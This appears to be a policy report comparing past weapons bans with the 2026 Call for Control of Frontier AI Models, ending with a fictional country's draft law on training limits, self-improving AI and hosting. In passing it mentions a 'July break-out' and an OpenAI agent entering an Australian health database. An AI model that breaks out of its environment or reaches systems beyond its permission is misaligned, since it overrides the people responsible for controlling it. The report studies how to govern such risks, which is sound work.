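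Campaigners had already asked for binding rules in 2025, when some 200 experts called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that Musk, Altman and Amodei did not join them, although all three had backed earlier statements about AI's dangers. eWeek attributed their absence to AI companies accepting voluntary commitments more readily than outside oversight. A year later the three executives were warning governments even more urgently, but Altman and Amodei's requests to the Security Council still fell well short of the limits the experts had wanted.

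### What the signatories have done since

The main international follow-up was a declaration on AI safety and security, signed in Paris on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, all early signatories of the Call, joined France in signing it. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the Call among the efforts that prepared the ground.

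They promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so that people can compare them. They committed to ensuring strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and checks by independent evaluators. According to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), Finland also joined the pledge to share warnings about serious incidents.

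This declaration goes further than the Call in one respect, because developers signed it themselves and accepted a role for national authorities. A government that sets a standard could now remind OpenAI or Anthropic of its promise. But it is still a political declaration, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were not among the first signatories, nor was any Chinese developer. Støre had hoped that the G7 would bring in the United States, but Canada and France were the only G7 members to sign that day. Only five of the 20 countries behind the original Call signed. France had taken over much of the diplomacy, though it had not signed the Call at its launch.

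Norway has done the most on record at home. Urke reported that the government had begun work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety and had asked specialists for advice, some of which it planned to use in following up the Call. On 6 November Micaelsen announced that AI safety would be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). As chair, Norway will have a regular meeting of ministers to work with, and four of the other countries in the group besides Finland had signed the Call.

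A week later Micaelsen's ministry appointed a panel to assess quickly what AI means for the country's basic security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). It has eight members under the researcher Olav Lysne and must report by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). In 2006 Norway suspended its cluster shells and tested them before it invited other governments to a conference, but on AI it made its appeal first and is now working out what it needs to protect. The panel's report may therefore give Norway a clearer idea of what to ask for next.

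Neither the Call nor any of these later steps commits a country to renouncing frontier AI development. Such a law would be unusual among the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which mostly concern uses of AI. Several leaders who want more control over AI also want more AI within their own reach. At the meeting where Micaelsen announced Norway's priorities, the Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement that their region had become too dependent on a few providers of digital services and infrastructure.

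French president Emmanuel Macron went furthest in this direction. On the day Trump spoke at the General Assembly, Macron said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build frontier open-source models. He also called for stronger controls on AI that week. He evidently saw no contradiction between making frontier AI safer and building it. A small state that considered renouncing frontier AI would have to persuade partners who were being invited to help build it.

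## What the cases share and where frontier AI differs

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models was nonbinding, as were the statements that began the weapons campaigns. Some of those campaigns led to treaties that governments with stockpiles to destroy joined, while others led to talks that have produced no treaty. Seven conditions might explain the difference.

| Condition | Landmines: Belgium, 1995 | Cluster munitions: Belgium and Norway, 2006 | Nuclear ships: New Zealand, 1985 | Nuclear weapons: Austria, 2014 | Autonomous weapons: Austria and others, since 2018 | Frontier AI: Norway and Finland, 2026 |
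|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state had the thing | Yes, a stockpile | Yes, 53,000 Norwegian shells | No | No | No known stock | No |
| Clear definition | Yes | After long dispute | Yes, but navies kept cargoes secret | Yes | No | No |
| Visible victims | Many | Many | From 1945 and nuclear tests | From 1945 and nuclear tests | First reports in 2026 | Hacked organisations, with worse harm feared |
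| Military value | Low for most who joined | Falling | Very high | Very high | High and rising | High, with large civilian gains |
| Consensus forum had just failed | Yes, in 1996 | Yes, in 2006 | No | Deadlocked since 1996 | Partly, in 2026 | No such forum |
| Second state with money and diplomats | Canada | Norway | None | Mexico | Hosts for conferences, none for treaty talks | France, for a declaration |
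| Civil campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no agreed demand |
| Result | 162 members | 112 members | No ally copied it | 75 members, none nuclear-armed | Talks until 2028 | No binding promise |

### Which conditions mattered

Every weapons case had a civil society campaign behind it, including the ones that stalled, so a campaign may be necessary but is not enough. The cases differ most sharply in the military value of the weapon. Most armies that gave up mines and cluster shells could manage without them, while nuclear-armed states regard their arsenals as essential and armies increasingly want autonomous drones. Six cases are not enough to isolate one cause, though, because the conditions tend to occur together. Governments find it easier to agree on a definition, and to pay for a conference, when few of them want the weapon.

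Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reached a similar result in a much wider survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. They distinguish between whether states want a ban and whether a ban can work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and usually give more weight to its value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but most governments have given up only chemical weapons as a matter of course. A ban is more likely to work when the line is clear, armies can obey it in practice, states can tell whether others are obeying, and few states have to agree.

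Military value is also partly a matter of opinion, which campaigners can change. *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, a working paper by Petrova, traces how campaign groups changed ideas about the usefulness of mines and cluster munitions by pointing to the harm they did. British and Norwegian officials, for example, thought much better of the M-85 bomblet before anyone tested it properly.

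An earlier attempt to restrict mines failed, which shows that low value is not enough either. *Changing History* (2017), a chapter on humanitarian arms control, describes the talks on protecting civilians in war that Switzerland hosted from 1974 to 1977. Sweden and other small states wanted to prohibit weapons such as mines. The major powers replied that only irresponsible guerrillas and poorly developed armies caused the problem, and the talks ended without any restriction on weapons. Mines were as harmful then as they were in 1997, but the chapter attributes the later success to the uncertainty after the Cold War, when nobody knew who would lead or which threats would matter, and small states and campaigners had room to set the agenda. Aid organisations had also reached the minefields by then, and evidence of the damage had accumulated. Governments that want limits on AI now have evidence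 of incidents, but the rivalry between the United States and China leaves them less room than campaigners had in the 1990s.

### Petrova's two explanations

Petrova has explained the spread of the two bans in different ways. In 2007 she argued that partnerships at home between campaigners and policymakers come first, and that national identity and diplomatic tradition then influence what the government does abroad. This fits 2006 well, because both countries had such partnerships but only Norway, which had hosted the landmine negotiations, went on to lead the talks.

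For AI, the 2007 study would predict that Norway convenes other governments again, as it did in September 2026. It would also predict trouble, because little domestic work preceded the Call. Støre and Stubb agreed on it at a dinner, apparently without pressure from a bill in parliament or a campaign at home. On this account, the first national law against dangerous AI development is more likely to begin with a legislator and a well-informed campaign group than with a foreign ministry. They would need a local story, which is hard but not impossible to find in a country without a frontier developer. Australia got one when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health database.

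The later explanation is about why governments join early. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the first to join wanted to be leaders, rather than copying their peers or reacting to public shaming, and that campaigners rewarded them with praise. Opposition from the United States, Russia and China even helped, because smaller states could distinguish themselves from these powers. In *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, Petrova extends the argument to Africa and Latin America, where governments saw the bans as a chance to show independence from the great powers. She considers their support crucial to both treaties.

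Her figures also lower the usual estimate of how much support a norm needs to take off. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, but Petrova's data supplement to *Naming and Praising* shows that only 29 states, or 15 percent, wanted an immediate ban on mines when Canada indicated in April 1996 that it would call a meeting. The comparable figure for cluster munitions was 30 states in November 2006.

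Support for bans on both mines and cluster munitions surged when a forum was failing and governments had to take sides, not when a parliament passed a law. In the monthly counts, four states backed a mine ban in August 1994 and twelve in March 1995, the month of Belgium's law. The number then rose by one to three at each count until October, when it reached 21. The largest jump before Canada's initiative became official, from 26 to 34, came in the weeks around the final session of the failing CCW review. Support grew more abruptly on cluster munitions. By Petrova's measure, only Belgium and Norway were on record at the start of 2006, and eight states by September. The number then rose to 30 in ten days at the November review conference, though some of those 30 wanted only negotiations on a treaty, a looser test than the one for mines.

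The talks on autonomous weapons show that having many willing governments is not enough to start a treaty. By the lowest count, 98 governments are willing to negotiate, more than three times as many as Canada or Norway had, but no government has invited the others to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The Call's first 21 countries, about 11 percent of UN members, are not comparable to Petrova's 15 percent, because they signed an appeal without obligations, while the states she counted had called for an immediate ban on mines. The share of states calling for an immediate ban on dangerous AI development is probably close to zero.

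Praise and status do seem to explain how quickly the Call gathered signatures. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes Støre texting Canada's prime minister and getting the reply "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes. Støre told the reporters about leaders who step forward and ask where they can take responsibility, and contrasted them with an American president who, as he heard it, cared only about beating China. This closely resembles Petrova's account of leadership with the United States as a foil.

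But a government can win this praise with little effort. If signing an appeal earns as much credit as passing a law, few ministers will bother with the law, so campaigners have to be stricter about what they applaud, as some are. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that AI companies promised shutdown mechanisms in the November declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

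Using the United States as a foil also has a drawback that it did not have for mines. The mine treaty helped clear fields in Mozambique without American participation, but an AI treaty without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Støre needs American cooperation, as he has said, and this limits how far he can use American reluctance to recruit others. The appeal to African and Latin American governments is weaker as well. Many of them had minefields and gained help with clearance, whereas renouncing advanced AI could look like accepting permanent dependence. The Call asks for more oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

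### Where frontier AI differs from the banned weapons

A government that stopped making or using mines removed some from the world, and it could ban them by giving orders to its own army. Frontier AI belongs to a few companies in two countries, so a government that bans its development is addressing companies that are mostly abroad. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that these companies can alter global security faster than governments and international bodies can design rules, and that their decisions about releasing a model affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

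The concentration could make control easier, though mainly for the two countries concerned. Scharre and Lamberth argue that an agreement has a better chance when it needs fewer states, and that the United States and the Soviet Union kept to some very complicated treaties partly because only two parties had to agree. This favours a bargain between Washington and Beijing over a norm that spreads from Oslo or Brussels. But the concentration may not last. Scharre and Lamberth expected AI to be widely available, and a small country may be able to match the abilities of today's leading companies in a few years. A pledge it made now would then start to limit what it could do, much as the promises of non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did once more countries could build a bomb.

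A small state without a frontier developer also cannot threaten to resume building dangerous AI if others break the rule, so it has to rely on persuasion. This is a disadvantage because Scharre and Lamberth found that states in wartime keep to limits largely out of fear of retaliation in kind. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet, though no law required it to, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. Persuasion has sometimes been enough, and Scharre and Lamberth accept that a sense of what is proper also restrains governments, but it works more slowly.

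Frontier AI is also harder to restrict than landmines because it has many civilian uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and say that a rule of "no AI" would be like deciding on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They note that states did restrict particular products of industry, such as poison gas, without closing chemical plants. That approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI, because a gas shell is a separate object from a fertiliser factory, while a single model may do accounts for one customer and break into a network for another.

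Governments also expect large gains from frontier AI. The signatories of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", whereas the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty wanted to eliminate antipersonnel mines. The leaders and aides who spoke to Zeff and colleagues thought Washington was reluctant to face the risks because AI was driving share prices and growth. Belgium's main mine maker, by contrast, had gone bankrupt years before the ban.

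Much of the feared harm also has not happened yet. The July break-out and the Australian case were real, but a hacked platform does not move people the way an injured child does, and the warnings that prompted Støre to act were about future events. Campaigners against mines could wait for evidence to accumulate, but if the worst predictions about AI are right, comparable evidence would come too late.

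The definition of frontier AI also changes, since a frontier model is ordinary a year later. A law could set a threshold of computing power, but developers may reach the same abilities with less. It could specify an ability instead, but testers would then need access that only the developer can give. Outsiders can roughly count a navy's ships, but they can see little of a model's training. Rosert and Sauer's objection to treating autonomous weapons as a type of object applies at least as strongly to frontier AI.

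### Rules made before the harm

Governments faced the problem of absent victims before AI and have sometimes solved it. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a researcher at the Hamburg peace institute, sorted weapons rules by whether states adopted them before a weapon was used in battle, while it was new and still uncommon, or after long and wide use. Rules on mines and cluster munitions came after long and wide use. The history of blinding lasers, which states regulated before their use in battle, is the most encouraging for a small state.

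In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution against blinding lasers for an international Red Cross conference. No army had used such a weapon, and most governments regarded the idea as science fiction. The Red Cross held expert meetings over the following years, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet that linked lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995 two types of blinding laser weapon came on the market, which convinced many officials that the danger was close. The Pentagon dropped its own programme, and in October the CCW adopted a ban by consensus. Nine years after the Swedish and Swiss draft, the major powers were part of the treaty, and the weapons had not blinded anyone in battle.

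The weapon made this easier because armies could do without permanent blinding. Scharre and Lamberth note that the ban still lets them use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. It prohibits only lasers designed to blind permanently, not those that may do so by accident. Scharre and Lamberth think early rules last longer when they target a weapon's intended effect instead of technical details that will change. By contrast, the Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not canisters, and Germany used canisters in the First World War.

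A rule about intent would fit AI less well than it fits lasers. Making a better range-finder rarely leads to people being permanently blinded, but a company that trains a model to write good code may unintentionally produce one that is also good at breaking into computers. A ban limited to models built for a dangerous purpose would miss such models, and the July break-out suggests that they deserve the most attention.

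The earliest modern example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on explosive bullets. Inventors had designed the bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 some would explode inside a human body. The Russian government offered to give them up if others did the same. It called a conference, and nineteen states signed the declaration. The text, as quoted by Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, binds them only "in case of war among themselves". Britain had asked for this limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars. The declaration still helped other governments argue for a ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets in 1899, which Britain accepted by 1907, so an early and flawed rule can lead to further rules.

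These precedents, though, are better evidence for acting early than for acting alone, because neither involved unilateral restraint. Russia, a great power, made its offer on condition that others accepted it, and Sweden and Switzerland proposed an international rule.

The attempt to ban bombing from the air is the discouraging precedent. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they believed more accurate airships would soon appear. Britain refused to ratify the ban. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and no longer wanted it, while Britain had begun to fear for its naval supremacy and supported an extension. Governments favoured the limit when they were behind, and American or Chinese officials could easily say the same about countries that call for restraint but have no frontier developer.

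An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1923 that no government adopted, and in the early 1930s other states rejected an American proposal to abolish bombers, partly because civil aircraft would have undermined it. The bombing of Guernica in 1937 caused outrage around the world, but far worse bombing of cities followed in the Second World War. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977. Visible victims may therefore not be enough to bring about a ban, and the case of lasers shows that they are not necessary either.

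The failed limits did leave something to build on, as defenders of early rules argue. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 draft when it condemned bombing in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court cited it in 1963 in judging the atomic bombings. That is little reassurance for AI if one failure could be irreversible. The people who built on the 1899 declaration had 78 years to do it, a period that included two world wars.

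### The case for a pledge and the case against

The argument that a small state's pledge could spread starts with blinding lasers. Governments dismissed that danger as science fiction too, and two small countries had secured a binding rule nine years later. There is already more evidence of danger from AI than there was from lasers in 1986, including a public break-out and warnings from the heads of AI companies. Petrova's figures suggest that about 30 governments can be enough to begin, provided one of them is willing to host the talks. A growing number of leaders want credit for acting on AI, and they can define themselves against the American president's position. Since mines became a scandal only after decades of use, an early rule on AI would have to come from states that are not yet profiting from it.

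A sceptic would point out that governments wanted limits on bombers before they had them, and lost interest as they caught up. Frontier AI promises both military advantage and economic growth, which no banned weapon ever did, and the two countries that matter are competing for it. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar quoted by Scharre and Lamberth, writes that if most states join a treaty but producers and users do not, "it would be difficult to argue that the ban is successful". Bower would dispute this for landmines, because states outside the treaty did restrain themselves for a time. But those states hardly needed landmines, so their restraint is weak evidence about AI.

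The sceptic has the stronger argument about frontier AI as a whole, but the balance is different for particular abilities because their value to developers varies so much. Help with making biological weapons resembles the blinding laser. Almost no honest customer needs it, and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons gives campaigners a rule to extend. AI systems that improve themselves resemble the bomber of 1907, since the leading companies and governments may regard them as the way to stay ahead. A small state would have a much better chance of getting others to follow a commitment on biological weapons than one on self-improvement, although self-improvement is the main concern of many of the people most worried about AI.

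## A worked example: a small state forbids dangerous AI development

A pledge that covers self-improvement is the harder case, so it is the better test of what a small state can do alone. Alvia is a fictional rich country with five million people, cheap hydroelectric power and no frontier developer, and all the numbers about it are illustrative. Foreign companies rent its data centres, the largest of which holds 20,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Its parliament wants to forbid dangerous AI development and can borrow wording from three recent texts, none of which is in force.

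### Three texts to borrow from

The closest model is a British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and some of the work that leads to it. *UK ASI Draft Bill*, also by ControlAI, a campaign group, presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government declined. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out, but this one at least helped to get the subject discussed. The House of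 Commons was due to hold its first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November (Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

The American text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

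The third text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards misaligned superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

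### A limit on training

The simplest ban would cover large training runs. Researchers measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, written as a power of ten, so 10²⁵ is ten times 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The American bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had written rules for them, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The British draft would require a minister to regulate computing power, but it contains no figure and leaves the details to later regulations.

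Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The draft treaty, with its 10²⁴ threshold, would forbid anyone to train another model with that much computation, whereas the American pause, with its 10²⁵ threshold, would not apply.

Alvia's largest data centre could pass either limit quickly. If each chip managed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in fourteen hours and 10²⁵ in six days. Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than sixteen such chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would need a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small laboratories could work unmonitored but could not train anything close to the frontier.

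A fixed limit also becomes looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three annually, as developers find better methods. After two years, a run just under 10²⁵ operations would therefore produce a model that would need nearly 10²⁶ today. Alvia could cut its limit by two-thirds every year to compensate, from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ in two years. Even then, a single invention could make this schedule too slow. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary operations about sevenfold. The law should therefore let the regulator lower the limit at once, but require a vote in parliament to raise it.

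Starting at 10²⁴ would be safer, since nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. But Alvia wants other countries to copy the law, and 10²⁵ is already the figure in the American bill. The higher threshold would also spare the universities and small companies that Alvia's neighbours would want to protect.

### A ban on self-improving systems

A training limit would miss developers who improve their models by other means, such as having AI agents search for better methods. The American bill shows how badly a ban on using AI this way could go wrong. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Instead, it lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first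 is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

The bill's sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. This criticism comes from an opinion piece against the bill in Reason, a libertarian magazine, but it is sound. If Alvia used the same wording, it might criminalise companies that use an ordinary coding assistant, and no neighbour would want to follow. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans but will need a better definition.

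The British draft bans an activity rather than a capacity. It would make pursuing automated AI research a crime, defined as having AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it sets or strongly influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each major stage. A programmer could still ask a model to fix a fault in training software, but a company could not let agents choose, run and learn from their own experiments.

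The approval is the weak point, because an employee could click "yes" at every stage without understanding any of it, and the company would arguably comply. Another part of the same ControlAI draft, on dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems, solves this problem by not counting "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement. Alvia could also apply that test to research.

Alvia would do better to leave superintelligence itself out of the law. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say current models already do. The British draft covers systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the country's armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. A system that could outwit the police of a country of five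 million might fail against Britain's, so the legal threshold would vary between countries that copied the text. Vague wording helped Belgium's parliament agree on cluster munitions, but it would not help a foreign court decide what a developer may do.

### A ban on hosting

Almost all the training in Alvia is for foreign companies, so the hosting rules matter more than the other two. The British draft covers anyone who facilitates the banned work, and it applies if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in Britain. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record each customer's identity, usage and, as far as they know, purpose. Any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it.

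A company could try to get round this by doing a third of a training run in Alvia and the rest elsewhere. Alvia's law should therefore count every operation in the run, wherever it happens, and apply if any of them use chips in Alvia.

The draft treaty would also require members to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains in a reply to critics. Alvia could reasonably adopt the bans on funding, hosting and equipping such research. Restrictions on teaching and publishing would be much harder to defend in a democracy, and imposing them on Alvia's universities would probably do little to prevent superintelligence.

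| | American bill | British draft | Draft treaty | Alvia's law (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause from 10²⁵ operations | No figure | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring from 10²² | Ban from 10²⁵, falling by two-thirds a year |
| Self-improvement | Ban on systems able to automate AI research | Ban on AI research with material autonomy | Ban on research that advances towards superintelligence | British wording, with genuine human approval |
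| Work abroad | Policy of seeking treaties and export controls | Not covered if wholly abroad | Ban on helping it anywhere | Ban on Alvian money, premises and equipment |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life | Left to members | 10 years |

Fines would matter more to a company than prison terms. Under the British draft, a court could fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and would normally have to order the model destroyed. A foreign developer with no other assets in Alvia could ignore the fine, but it could still lose a model stored there.

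### What Alvia controls

The law directly governs only the chips on Alvian territory. The country also has other means of influence, which affect different people at different speeds.

| Lever | What Alvia could do | Likely effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Refuse banned work and inspect customers | Immediate, but only for chips in Alvia |
| Electricity | Refuse grid connections and power contracts | Strong for planned sites, since cheap power is what attracts them |
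| Home market | Exclude products from companies that do the banned work elsewhere | Small, since they would lose only five million customers |
| Public purchasing | Buy only from developers that accept outside testing | Small alone, larger if several governments buy together |
| Investment fund | Sell its shares in developers, or use them to vote for limits | Mostly symbolic, as other investors would buy the shares |

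The reach of these levers depends on where the world's computing power is located. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity of the large AI clusters they could identify, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries had about 10 percent. They could identify only a minority of the world's clusters, and companies have built many more since, so the current shares may differ.

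Chip-making equipment gives a state much more influence, but few small states have it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, and two Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. The team names the Netherlands and Taiwan, along with the United States and China, as countries that would need to take part in a halt.

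Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, but it did so under American pressure. If it withheld them from factories that supply American AI companies, Washington could retaliate by blocking exports of the American parts used in the machines. Withholding them would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones and computers. The effect on AI development would be slow, because the factories would keep the machines they have, and the chips already in data centres would run for years.

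### Refusing to be a haven

Alvia's ban would do more good if a large country had already limited its own developers. Suppose Congress passed the American pause. Without Alvia's ban, a company could finish a forbidden model by renting Alvia's largest data centre for a week. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody elsewhere did. A country that lets foreign developers use its chips shortens those delays.

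The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists other ways that countries outside a halt could undermine it. Members could secretly move research to those countries, and scientists could follow. Companies there could undercut competitors that obey the rules and lobby their own governments to stay out of the halt. Members would have to spend money monitoring even harmless outsiders. Alvia would save them that expense by opening its data centres to inspection.

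One country's refusal achieves little while other countries will still host the training run. Suppose three countries, including Alvia, have enough spare chips for a large run. If only Alvia refuses, the company goes to one of the other two and loses a few weeks at most. If all three refuse, the company has to build a new site. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when the last country refuses, so each government can say that its own refusal makes no difference.

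Alvia has two reasons to act anyway. First, refusing is easier before any company has offered to spend billions in the country. Second, legislators in Washington who oppose a pause can argue that the work would move abroad, and that argument becomes weaker each time a possible host country forbids such work. Alvia's law could therefore help slightly to bring about the larger limits on which its value depends.

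### How outsiders could check

Other governments would have to take Alvia's word for all this unless they could check. The training limit is the easiest part to check. Thousands of specialised chips are hard to hide, and Alvia's largest site would draw roughly 30 megawatts, which the grid operator would notice. But electricity bills would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways for chips to report their own use.

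The British draft would allow inspectors to enter business premises, copy records and test a developer's systems without letting the developer watch. Officials could use what they learned only to enforce the act, with limited exceptions for sharing it with other governments. That restriction is sensible in a domestic law, but Alvia's audience is abroad, so it should publish the total capacity of its data centres and the results of inspections, and invite experts from other countries to take part. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly relies on both government reports and outside researchers.

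The ban on self-improvement would be harder to check, because a few researchers can let agents run experiments without using much power, so outsiders would depend on interviews and informants. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Few of them would be in Alvia. The British draft would give informants a secure channel and immunity if they acted in good faith, and make it a crime to retaliate against them.

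### Making the law hard to undo

Other governments will also ask whether Alvia would keep its promise once breaking it became profitable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how a much stronger country, the United States, could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will uphold it, and it identifies two difficulties that also apply to Alvia.

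The first difficulty is that power can shift, so keeping the promise may later mean giving up far more than it does today. Alvia gives up little now, but in five years a foreign developer might offer to pay a tenth of the national budget for the right to train there. The second difficulty is that the state's intentions may change, since the government that makes a promise may lose the next election.

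A government can respond by "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer more if it breaks its word. It usually does this by making the promise in public, so that voters and other governments can punish a reversal. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to foreigners if the country seemed to gain from it. Finland's exit from the Mine Ban Treaty supports their view, since it seems to have done the government little harm at home or abroad. Alvia would therefore need more than a declaration. It could require a two-thirds majority for repeal and write the ban into a treaty with its neighbours, so that repealing it would also break the treaty.

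The stronger method is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared conduct difficult or impossible. Alvia could sell its spare electricity to aluminium smelters on twenty-year contracts. It could also license only data centres without the fast links between chips that large training runs normally use, though developers may learn to train large models without them. Both steps would survive a change of government better than a statute, but they would cost Alvia money from the start.

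The length of notice matters too. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that limits AI training, based on the four-month construction time, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. Four months would be too short for Alvia, which already has the chips and could start a forbidden run within days. The MIRI draft gives a withdrawing state twelve months, during which it must help neutralise its large chip clusters. Alvia could adopt the same rule.

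Making the law so rigid has a drawback. Finke argues that governments prefer agreements they can leave, especially when their view of AI may change quickly, and that a state with no lawful exit is more likely to cheat. The permanence that convinces Alvia's rivals may also deter neighbours that might have copied the law. A twelve-month exit seems a fair compromise because a later government could change course, but not in time to win a particular contract.

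### Would other states follow?

Suppose Alvia passes the law and nine other small states watch. Each will join once a certain number of others have done so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar one does not. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| State | Joins once this many others have | Share of the world's frontier compute | Running total |
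|---|---|---|---|
| Alvia | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| C | 2 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| D | 3 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| E | 4 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| F | 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| G | 6 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| H | 7 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| I | 8 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| J | 9 | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Alvia is willing to join alone, so it joins first. B will join once one other state has, so it follows. C, which requires two, joins next, and so on until all ten have joined. An observer might attribute this to the strength of Alvia's example.

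If a new government in D is slightly more cautious, it might want four other states to join first instead of three. Alvia, B and C would join as before, but D and E would each be waiting for a fourth member and neither would join first, so the spread would stop at three. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and Alvia's law would be the same, but the observer would now call it a failure.

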